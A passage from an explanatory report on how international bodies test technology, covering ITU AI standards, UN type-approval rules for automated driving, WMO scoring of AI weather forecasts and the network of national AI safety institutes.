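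Most of the existing references come from organizations that work on standards. ITU's 2025 report on AI standards cites the agent standard as proof that ITU-T has begun to address the problems of agents, and the World Internet Conference cites it as an example of the growing number of application standards. AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)*, part of a British catalogue, lists many of the F.748 texts. ITU's record for the agent standard also names two projects that the drafters kept in contact with at IEEE, an international engineers' association that writes standards. None of these organizations reports testing a model with the agent standard.

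The ITU text has competition even in China. 国家标准化管理委员会's *人工智能 大模型* (2025), a national standard on metrics and methods for testing large models, took effect on 28 February 2025, 16 days before ITU approved F.748.44. It has sections on test datasets and on understanding and generation, the first two abilities on ITU's list. On 14 March, the Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会), an industry association, issued *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2025), which sets out requirements and assessment methods. A Chinese developer who needs a certificate for the home market will probably turn to the national standard first. CAICT sponsored F.748.44 and evaluates Chinese companies' AI products, so it is the organization most likely to test with the standard, if any organization does, and would perhaps be its main user.

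The GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, has produced a working test of language models in telecommunications, ITU's own field. Mobile Europe reported that the GSMA launched this open set of benchmarks with support from Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. *Khalifa University announces new telecom AI model benchmarks*, from Middle East AI News, describes one dataset of 10,000 multiple-choice questions on telecoms terms, research and standards, and another of 500 mathematical problems that experts selected. In a third, models must find the cause of network faults from synthetic data based on real network records.

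The organizers publish each model's scores. GPT-4 got less than 75% on the multiple-choice questions and less than 40% on classifying technical standards documents. GPT-5 later came first overall, with 65.55%. These scores can somewhat help an operator choose a model to assist its engineers, although the questions are public and developers may train on them.

ITU (2025) also called for a consolidated method of comparing models, in a technical report on generative AI in telecoms networks. The report assesses models on relevant tasks and is meant to prepare for further work by standards bodies and industry groups. However, it is informational and is not a Recommendation. Although the GSMA benchmarks have no formal standing either, operators can use them because the questions and scores exist.

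### What ITU's totals count

ITU-T had published more than 120 standards on AI by April 2025, according to ITU figures cited by the World Internet Conference. They cover the technology itself, such as machine learning and cloud platforms; its use in telecoms networks, smart cities and multimedia; and its effects on society, such as deepfakes and the handling of personal data. Only a small share of them deal with how to test a model.

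At its two-week meeting in July 2026, Study Group 21 consented to 46 texts, of which 11 came from its AI experts. Those 11 include the criteria for vision models, which belong to the family on assessing foundation models, and a text on evaluation metrics for "large language model operators". Two others cover knowledge bases for household robots, and one covers sharpening video with AI.

The same meeting opened 63 new work items and closed eight. Five of the eight belonged to the AI experts, including one on AI-generated text and one on evaluating software that reads printed characters. Closing items that nobody is working on is sensible, but with about eight opened for every one closed, the total will keep growing. Each new item also needs reviewers, so the texts on testing have to compete for them with work on cloud gaming and virtual reality.

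A count of Recommendations rises by one whether the new text supplies a complete test or describes an architecture, and whether thousands of engineers use it or none do. Such a count is also an easy target to meet. China's goal of helping to write more than 20 international standards is also a count, so a standard on household robots contributes as much to it as a benchmark that regulators would require.

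## UN vehicle regulations for automated driving

ITU Recommendations are voluntary, but a carmaker must pass a UN test before it can sell a car that drives itself on the motorway in Germany or Japan. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) sets the test. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but countries from every continent take part. It dates from 1952 and meets three times a year, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. Carmakers and technology companies also attend, but only governments vote.

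WP.29 has six working parties. The one for automated vehicles, GRVA, began work in 2018. Its members are mostly officials from transport ministries and vehicle approval authorities. Industry associations, research organizations and campaign groups submit papers and comment on drafts.

### Two treaties

Many countries control car safety through type approval. A government authority has a sample of a new model tested and, if the sample passes, allows the manufacturer to sell identical vehicles. Under a 1958 UN treaty, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it, so a car approved under a shared regulation in France doesn't need to be tested against it again in Japan.

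The United States never joined the 1958 Agreement, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks afterwards. A second treaty, from 1998, lets countries with different systems agree on global technical regulations without recognizing each other's approvals. After a vote, each country is expected to start its own process for putting all or part of the text into national law. If it decides it can't, it explains why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Countries can also keep their own stricter rules.

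| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement | Applies Regulation 157 | Who certifies a new car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approval authority |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approval authority |
| China | No | Yes | No | Government certification |
| United States | No | Yes | No | The manufacturer |

Adoption requires a qualified majority of the countries voting under the 1958 Agreement and consensus under the 1998 Agreement (European Commission, 2025). EU governments settle a common position before each session. After the vote, a regulation under the 1958 Agreement goes to all the parties, and it fails if more than a fifth of them object within six months. A country that objects to a successful regulation does not have to apply it.

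### What Regulation 157 tests

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane while the person in the driver's seat does something else. This is known as Level 3 automation, meaning that the system drives but the person must take over when prompted. According to the United Nations treaty record, WP.29 adopted the regulation on 24 June 2020 and it took effect on 22 January 2021. The record lists 57 parties that apply it, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia.

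The original version covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice that meant motorway traffic jams. The sensors had to see at least 46 metres ahead, according to Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021). A later version, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h for vehicles that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safe stopping place. Its requirements are far more specific than anything in ITU's texts on foundation models:

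| Situation | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Following a car at 60 km/h | Stay at least 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) behind |
| The car ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision |
| A pedestrian walks across in plain view at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| The driver leaves the seat for more than a second | Ask the driver to take over |
| The driver ignores a request to take over | Start bringing the car to a stop, normally after at least 10 seconds |

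When a slower car cuts in from the next lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time to impact, at the moment the other car enters the lane, is longer than the speed difference in metres per second divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. The 12 is twice a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, and the 0.35 seconds effectively allows for a delay before the brakes act.

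If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, the difference is 5.6 metres per second and the threshold is about 0.8 seconds, or 4.5 metres. The system has to avoid the other car if it cuts in five metres ahead, but if it cuts in three metres ahead, a collision does not automatically mean failure. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

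Because no list can cover every motorway situation, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" in situations that aren't listed. An annex provides two models for calculating what such a driver could avoid. In one, a simulated driver notices the danger, reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. If that driver would still crash, the model classes the crash as unpreventable. The software for this model is free to download, so a manufacturer and a regulator can run the same case and get the same answer. The models are only guidance, and an authority can accept another argument.

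### Who does the testing

The manufacturer applies to a national approval authority and hands over a representative vehicle. A testing organization that works for the authority, called a technical service, then carries out or witnesses track tests with dummy cars, motorcycles and pedestrians. It also checks the system on public roads.

The authority, not the manufacturer, chooses the exact speeds and distances for each test. The pass criteria apply to any combination of conditions in which the manufacturer says the system works, and the authority may add its own tests. This avoids the problem of keeping test cases secret, which the health focus group never solved. A cut-in can happen at countless combinations of speed and distance, and the formula gives the right answer for each, so the tester can easily create new cases.

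Track tests cover only a small part of the situations a system will meet on the road, so the regulation adds an audit. Manufacturers have to explain how the system works, which hazards they have considered and how they have dealt with them. Auditors check selected hazards to see whether the explanation is sound and whether the engineers did what the documents describe. They also simulate a fault in at least one component and watch how the car reacts. Simulations can serve as supporting evidence, but they can't replace the physical tests.

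The manufacturer must also have a process for monitoring crashes after the cars go on sale, and must report critical incidents to the authority. Software relevant to the approval carries an identification number, and the manufacturer must tell the authority about changes to the sensors. New software versions were also a problem in WHO's evaluations of X-ray software.

Traffic law remains national, so an approval does not settle whether drivers may use the system, nor does it show how many people do. Authorities notify one another of each approval they grant or refuse, but nobody seems to publish a running total, which is probably small. Germany's vehicle authority granted the best-known approvals, to Mercedes-Benz in December 2021 and later to BMW, and both companies offered the feature as an option on luxury models. Still, even a handful of approvals is more evidence of practical effect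 than there is for the F.748 standards, and each one involved a real product that would otherwise have stayed off the market.

### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted two texts on automated driving systems, including those that need no driver. UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 Agreement, leads to type approvals that other countries accept. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 sets essentially the same technical requirements for countries under the 1998 Agreement. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations, partly because many were written for vehicles with a steering wheel and pedals.

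Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's parties on 30 July, so they have six months, until the end of January, to object, and nobody can get an approval under the regulation before then. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave the January date, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. The global technical regulation has no effect on a carmaker until a country puts it into national law.

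Unlike Regulation 157, the new rules contain almost no numbers. The fullest public account of the text is *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft from January. It quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The general standard, according to UN News, is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

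It is close to impossible to prove with test drives alone that an automated driving system is as safe as human drivers. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its system's death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death. A major software update could make much of that evidence outdated.

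The regulators therefore require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence for each step. A company that wants to run driverless taxis, for example, first has to define the conditions they will operate in, such as one city, speeds up to 50 km/h and no snow. One of its claims might be that the taxis can detect pedestrians at night, supported by track tests, simulations and logs from test drives. An authority would look for gaps in the argument. If all the simulated pedestrians are adults, the simulations provide little evidence that the taxis can detect children.

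Evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible and explain their limits, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and fixing risks from design through the vehicles' time on the road. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically.

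After launch, the company must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a data recorder, and the authorities must be able to retrieve its data in a standard format. Deaths are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has been studying which everyday driving measurements might. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the Commission presented research to the drafting group in October 2026 based on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. A regulator could use such measurements to identify a fleet that keeps driving too close to other vehicles long before anyone gets hurt.

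### How long it took

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2015 | WP.29 starts its programme on automated driving |
| June 2018 | WP.29 sets up GRVA |
| 2019 | A framework document sets out safety principles |
| 24 June 2020 | WP.29 adopts Regulation 157 |
| 22 January 2021 | Regulation 157 takes effect |
| 4 January 2023 | The 130 km/h version takes effect |
| January 2026 | GRVA approves the drafts of the global rules |
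| 24 June 2026 | WP.29 adopts the global rules |
| End of January 2027 | Regulation 185 takes effect, unless more than a fifth of parties object |

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* dates the start of the programme to 2015. Regulation 157 took about five years from then, and the global rules took eleven. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes two of those eleven years as intensive drafting. ITU took 28 months to produce its general framework on foundation models, which companies will not have to use, unlike the global rules.

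In June 2024, GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, answered the charge of slowness by pointing out that rules for electric vehicles were also ready before the cars reached the market, as The Star's *UN* (2024) reported. This was a fair answer for fully driverless cars in Europe, but it was less convincing by 2026, when companies in the United States and China were already running them commercially. The EU had adopted its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in August 2022 without waiting for the UN, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

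### Who will apply the global rules

Officials from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States helped write the new texts, and all six backed them. This is a much broader group than the Chinese organizations behind ITU's tests for foundation models. China was prominent here too. Its industry ministry claimed a leading role in drafting the core content and said it had submitted dozens of proposals and shared test data, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

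Applying a global text at home is harder than supporting it in Geneva, and among countries outside the 1958 Agreement, China has gone furthest toward doing so. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that China's own mandatory standard was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026. The standard builds on the global text but adds clearer minimum requirements for each level of automation and a set of standardized test scenarios.

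The United States is unlikely to adopt the regulation. Sidley thought it would "almost certainly" not copy the text into US regulations, because federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. In July 2026 NHTSA instead opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters include safety cases and safety management systems, so the UN's ideas may reach American companies without legal force. Guichard told Xinhua (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026) that the regulation created a framework "to legally enable fully autonomous vehicles". That overstates its effect in the United States, where a number of states already allow them and the federal government doesn't intend to adopt the text.

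### Objections to the rules

The criticism that the rules are too narrow fits the first version of Regulation 157, which applied to very little driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), the drafting group had agreed to start with passenger cars so that it could meet its deadline. WP.29 extended the regulation to trucks, buses and coaches in late 2021 and later to higher speeds. Early on, experts from Japan, Canada and the United States opposed proposals to extend it, and another expert mentioned the difficulties that Level 3 systems pose for testing organizations and approval authorities. Starting with a small test that the authorities could run was probably the right decision. The health focus group instead took a broad approach, covering 24 topics.

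The complaint that the new rules rely on the manufacturer's own evidence is harder to answer. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer writes the safety case, runs most of the tests and collects the data after launch. An authority with a few specialists may find it hard to challenge a document prepared by hundreds of engineers. Under mutual recognition, approval from the most lenient authority can let a vehicle into dozens of countries.

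Defenders of the rules argue that fixed tests would be worse, because no list of scenarios could cover every situation in a city and companies would tune their cars to whatever was on the list. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, praised the rules for not favouring any technology or use. AAMVA (2026), the association of American licensing officials, also preferred performance requirements to prescriptive rules in its comments to NHTSA. Defenders also argue that authorities can audit the company, demand more tests and withhold approval.

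Both are reasonable, but they depend heavily on the skill of the authorities. WP.29 seems to recognize this. In November 2026 its working party submitted a long guidance document on what evidence to expect, intended to get different authorities to apply the rules the same way. A series of workshops on the same subject began in October, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan. The secretaries come from the carmakers' international association and the association of the German TÜV testing companies, which will be among the organizations applying the rules.

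The car's software may also be harder to audit than the rules assume. Many developers are moving to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding when to brake. Japan warned the drafting group in October that such a system is a black box. Investigators may not be able to find out why it made a decision or reproduce what it did before a crash. Japan proposed identifying the problems before considering amendments, so specific rules are probably years away.

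The global rules also have gaps in simpler matters. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off films or games on its own screens as soon as it asks the driver to take over. In September, three months after the global rules were adopted, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed adding a similar requirement to them. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology".

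### What general-purpose AI lacks

Companies will follow these regulations despite their weaknesses, mainly because most large markets require some official proof that a new car is safe before anyone can register it. Developers therefore need a test result even if they disagree with the test. Most countries have no equivalent requirement for general-purpose AI. A company can release a chatbot in the United States without official approval. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models but doesn't make them wait for an authority's approval. China comes closest, since public chatbots there must undergo a security assessment and be registered with the authorities, but no other country is obliged to accept the result.

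The second advantage was that approval authorities already existed. They had decades of experience with brakes and crash tests, a network of testing organizations and a treaty for recognizing each other's work. WP.29 had to write a new test, but it didn't have to persuade countries to create bodies to run it. A new body for general-purpose AI would need staff, money, legal powers and the trust of other governments before its first test had any effect.

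The third is the car itself. It is a physical object with a number plate, and it has to pass through a port or a factory gate. An authority can seize it, and investigators can examine it after a crash. A model reaches its users over the internet, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can keep running it after the developer withdraws it. A car also has a limited job, so its manufacturer can say where the system works, and everyone agrees that hitting a pedestrian is a failure. A chatbot's users may ask it for a poem, a diagnosis or a chemical recipe, and it can't be compared with a competent and careful human because no one person does all of those things.

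The safety case, the management audit and incident reporting depend less on the product being a car, so Regulation 185 is a better model for AI than the formulas of Regulation 157. A developer of general-purpose models could write a safety case arguing, for example, that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. Outside experts could challenge the argument, but a safety case is useful mainly when somebody can reject it.

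A regulator does not have to approve products in advance to enforce a standard. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but they take federal standards seriously because the government can investigate them and order a recall. A country that doesn't want to license AI models could do the same, with a legal standard, a duty to report incidents and an agency that can force a company to withdraw a model. It would still need a test to enforce, and there is no agreed test yet for general-purpose AI.

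## World Meteorological Organization scores for AI weather forecasts

Weather services agreed on how to test forecasts long before anyone used AI to make them. Forecasting centres in the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) use the same method to measure their forecast errors every day, and they exchange the results every month. This work has no end date, unlike that of the health focus group, which closed after writing its documents.

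The rules were designed for numerical weather prediction, in which a computer starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. They are in a manual annexed to WMO's Technical Regulations, WMO (2023), which applies to the centres in WMO's forecasting network that produce global forecasts. The main requirements for a single global forecast are:

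| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Variables in the upper air | Temperature, wind and geopotential height (roughly, the height at which air pressure falls to a given value) |
| Variables near the ground | Air pressure at sea level, temperature, wind, 24-hour precipitation |
| Start times | Midnight and noon, Coordinated Universal Time |
| Range | Upper air: every 24 hours up to ten days ahead |
| Grid for upper-air scores | One point every 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude |
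| Right answer | The centre's own analysis and a common list of weather balloon stations; surface weather stations for most variables near the ground |
| Delivery | Monthly |

An analysis is a centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment, which it makes by combining observations with a short forecast from its own model. The grid matters because comparing two models at different levels of detail would be unfair to one of them.

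### Who keeps the scores

WMO's Congress, in which all its members vote, approved the current basis of the system in June 2011. It also gave the job of collecting and publishing the scores to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization based in Reading, England. According to ECMWF (2011), the changes included a finer grid (the old one had a point every 2.5 degrees), a common record of normal weather, and a method of converting forecasts to the grid without blurring them. A WMO commission had recommended the new arrangement the year before, according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification*.

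As lead centre, ECMWF must keep an archive, display the results on a website, supply the reference data and ask centres about missing or suspect scores. The Japan Meteorological Agency does the same for ensembles, sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting points to show how uncertain the outlook is.

Each centre calculates its own scores, and ECMWF, which publishes them, is also a competitor and usually comes first. This is an obvious weakness, but the centres have to share many of their forecasts and they use the same balloon stations, so a false score would be fairly easy to detect. WMO sets no pass mark. The scores are meant to help national forecasters decide which model to trust and to help the centres improve.

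### Root mean square error

The best-known of the required scores is root mean square error. To calculate it, take the difference between forecast and outcome at each place, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. Suppose two models forecast the temperature in four towns:

| Town | Actual | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12°C | 14°C | 12°C |
| 2 | 18°C | 16°C | 18°C |
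| 3 | 21°C | 23°C | 21°C |
| 4 | 25°C | 23°C | 29°C |

Model A is wrong by 2 degrees in all four towns. Each squared error is 4, so the average is 4 and the root mean square error is 2 degrees. Model B is right in three towns and wrong by 4 degrees in the fourth. Its squared errors are 0, 0, 0 and 16, which also average 4, so its root mean square error is 2 degrees as well. Model B's average error is 1 degree, but squaring gives large errors more weight.

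Any score from a limited number of days depends partly on luck. If a centre supplies daily scores, the lead centre estimates the margin of error by recalculating the average many times from random samples of days. It draws the days in blocks of three because the weather is similar from one day to the next, so consecutive forecasts are not independent tests.

### AI models arrive

An AI weather model learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over a few hours, then repeats that step to forecast several days ahead. Most are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of global weather over several decades. Training takes a lot of computing, but a trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on hardware far smaller than the supercomputers that physics-based models need.

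*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) traces the start of the AI weather forecasting race to a group of models that appeared between 2022 and early 2023, including NVIDIA's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. *The Impact of AI on NHMS activities* (Bouchet, Stav and Honda, 2025), by WMO staff, includes a timeline with two AI models before 2022 and more than 40 by autumn 2025.

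ECMWF built its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It began running a single-forecast version operationally on 25 February 2025 and an ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS errors for most variables were typically 5–15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based model in the medium range (up to 15 days ahead).

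That comparison does not seem to have come from WMO's exchange. The annual *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores that centres exchange under WMO's rules in one section and those of AI models in another. For the AI comparison, ECMWF runs GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other outside models from its own analysis and scores them alongside AIFS. AIFS and GraphCast forecast the upper air about equally well. The AI models led ECMWF's physics-based model by about a third of a day, so their forecasts for five days and eight hours ahead were about as good as its forecasts for five days ahead. The physics-based model led other centres by a similar margin.

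At a workshop in Montreal in October 2025, researchers discussed how to compare AI and physics-based models fairly. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Verification of AI models in Operational Centers* (2025) said the results would inform an ongoing revision of WMO's scoring rules. WMO also supports a project to build a common database of forecasts from both kinds of model. In 2026 a WMO task team was reviewing the rules, and WMO (2026) put amendments to the manual on the agenda for a commission session in November.

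Nearly four years passed between the first of these AI models and the Montreal workshop, so WMO's written rules have lagged behind the technology, much as ITU's have. The delay did less harm at WMO because ECMWF already had the data, scores and staff to test the new models without a new rule.

The existing rule that a centre must check its forecasts against its own analysis also fits AI models badly, because a technology company may have no analysis of its own and start its model from ECMWF's. The rule has drawbacks even for traditional centres, because a centre's model influences the analysis its forecasts are checked against. Haiden and colleagues found that when each centre used its own analysis, ECMWF did not have the lowest errors for low-level tropical winds in the first two days, but when the centres used observations, it had the smallest overall error in the tropics. This is a good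 reason to keep weather-balloon observations in the test.

### The AI Weather Quest

AI models have also competed in the AI Weather Quest, a live contest that WMO endorses as a pilot project. ECMWF launched it on 14 August 2025 with EU funding, and anyone can enter. Every week, teams forecast temperature, air pressure and precipitation around the world for 19 to 25 days ahead and 26 to 32 days ahead. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day that far ahead, so the teams forecast probabilities.

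For each place and time of year, the organizers divide the usual range of weather into five equally likely classes, such as temperature bands from the coldest fifth to the warmest. A team gives a probability for each class, and the organizers compare its forecast with climatology, which gives every class a 20% chance. They use the ranked probability skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as climatology and negative for a worse one.

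Suppose a team gives the classes, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The score is about 0.68 if the week is in the warmest fifth and about −0.83 if it is in the coldest fifth. A team that exaggerates its confidence will therefore lose more in its bad weeks than it gains in its good ones.

The organizers publish scores weekly and add them up over 13-week periods. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams, with 194 members and 74 models, took part in the first two periods. The teams included Microsoft, NVIDIA, the China Meteorological Administration, several universities and a climate centre in Kenya. National weather services and similar bodies led only about 12% of the teams, although they are the ones who would use the forecasts.

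Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that five models beat climatology at both ranges in the first period, from September to November 2025, and seven did in the second. A Microsoft-led team came first in both periods with a model that uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. The model was significantly better than the uncorrected forecasts for all three variables. The best purely data-driven model, a version of AIFS, had a clear advantage only for precipitation.

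These results are more modest than those for the medium range, and a developer would have had little reason to publish them on its own initiative. They also suggest that physics-based models remain necessary at this range, if only as input for AI. ECMWF both ran and entered the contest, and in the second period its team finished third at one range and fourth at the other. The other teams could check the scoring because the organizers publish all the forecasts after each period.

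ECMWF is continuing the contest for a second year. It plans to add regional scores and a forecast of the number of days with tropical storms, and to release forecasts as soon as each week's submissions close.

### What an average can hide

A model can improve its average score while getting worse at the forecasts that matter most. Suppose the old model's wind speed forecasts are wrong by 2 metres per second on each of 99 ordinary days and by 10 on a storm day. Its root mean square error is 2.23. A new model is wrong by 1.5 on the ordinary days and by 15 on the storm day, for a score of 2.12. The new model is 5% better by this measure, but a port that relied on it would be less prepared for the storm.

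Haiden and Chevallier found that AIFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model but was generally worse at predicting their strength, which it tends to underestimate. One reason is that AIFS has a grid spacing of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. ECMWF upgraded AIFS in 2026, so the size of the problem may have changed. WMO's Congress acknowledged the general problem in October 2025, when it agreed to bring AI into the forecasting network but noted "considerable challenges" with local high-impact weather, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025).

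WMO's standard upper-air scores would not reveal errors in a cyclone's strongest winds, because the scores use points up to 167 km apart (1.5 degrees) and those winds can fit between them. The surface scores are better, since centres report how often they correctly forecast winds above 5, 10 and 15 metres per second at each station. But hurricane-force winds start at about 33 metres per second, so forecasts of a strong wind and a hurricane can fall into the same top category. WMO has separate rules for scoring cyclone forecasts, and those scores are the best starting point for users concerned about storms.

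AI developers can also train a model on the measure that others will use to judge it. Many AI weather models learn by minimizing squared error, which favours forecasts that hedge between possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 30 metres per second to one and 10 to the other. A model that picks a town will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, which gives a root mean square error of about 14 over many such storms. A model that forecasts 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10, so it gets a better score of 10 even though it never forecasts the 30-metre-per-second winds.

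Ensembles reduce this problem because some of their forecasts can put the storm in one town and some in the other. But ECMWF (2025) trained the AIFS ensemble on a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which is also one of the measures WMO requires for ensembles. This is legitimate, since the model still has to predict weather that has not happened yet, but the score may overstate its skill relative to models that were not trained this way.

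The remedy is to use several measures, including some that developers did not train on. ECMWF publishes "forecast activity" for AIFS and the outside models, which indicates whether a forecast varies as much as real weather does. WMO's rules only recommend the equivalent statistics, and it would be sensible to make them mandatory in the revision. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI weather models have yet to be properly assessed in depth.

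### A test that renews itself

Even with these faults, WMO's scores are better evidence about AI than most tests from other UN bodies, mainly because weather stations, balloons and satellites record the actual weather every day. A centre that forecasts at midnight and noon makes 730 forecasts a year, which at ten forecast ranges gives 7,300 comparisons for each variable and region.

Live scoring of weather forecasts is more convincing than a benchmark built on earlier years, because developers can train on past weather but not on future weather. A live test therefore needs no hidden test set.

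Continuous scoring also shows when a model is getting out of date, which a one-time certificate would miss. Haiden and colleagues found that AI models tend to lose some of their lead over physics-based models unless developers retrain them on recent data.

A country can't forecast its own weather for more than a day or two without observations from other countries, so governments were sharing them long before AI models existed. WMO therefore did not have to persuade anyone to supply the data. ECMWF's *Working with the WMO* calls this exchange of observations a prerequisite for all its forecasting. The weather services also want the scores for their own use. Companies don't have to take part, but ECMWF can run a published model itself, so it doesn't always need their cooperation.

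Other kinds of AI could be tested this way if somebody recorded the outcome regardless of what the model predicted. A rain gauge records rainfall whether or not a model forecast it. But in tuberculosis screening, normally only the people the software flags get a laboratory test, so a programme never learns about most of the cases the software missed. It could estimate how many there are by also testing a random sample of the people the software cleared, though that sample, like the one for choosing a threshold, would often have to be large.

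General-purpose AI is harder to evaluate. A chatbot's predictions about elections or prices can be scored in this way, but no instrument records whether its summary of a contract was good. Governments want to prevent the events that would show whether a model has the most dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so testers have to devise test questions as a substitute.

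## National AI safety institutes and their joint tests

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to develop and run tests of advanced AI, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Some of these institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within about a year. The larger institutes, unlike ITU, employ engineers who run tests themselves.

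### Status, money and access to models

Most institutes are units of a ministry or public research body, and most began with a government decision rather than a law or treaty. The British institute (UK AISI) is part of the technology ministry, which renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute (US AISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The EU's AI Office has a wider role because it also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

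The institutes' budgets have differed greatly. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, Canada promised C$50 million over five years, and the American institute began with up to $10 million. When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned a staff of 140, including lawyers and economists. These are launch figures and a poor guide to what each body can spend now.

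Access to a model before its release is especially valuable because the developer can still fix problems. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes an early case, in which the British and American institutes jointly tested o1 for a limited period before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024.

OpenAI gave that access voluntarily, and an institute that can't demand access to a model has to keep developers' trust. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warned that companies might withhold information if an institute shared their secrets too widely. The paper proposes that the British and American institutes freely share evaluation standards and software with other countries but not, by default, access to unreleased models or pre-release test results. Most other institutes would then test only models already public. The AI Office has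 a stronger position because the AI Act lets it request documents from developers and evaluate models itself.

### Ten members

The institutes formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after their governments announced the plan in Seoul. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The membership was the same in 2026. If every EU country counts, the network covers 35 of ITU's 194 member states.

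China is the most important country missing from the network. India and all of Latin America are also absent, and Kenya is the only African member. The network has little contact with the Chinese organizations that write ITU's tests for foundation models, though both groups work on the same problem. China's absence leaves those organizations outside the network, and no organization from a network country appears on the public record of the ITU tests.

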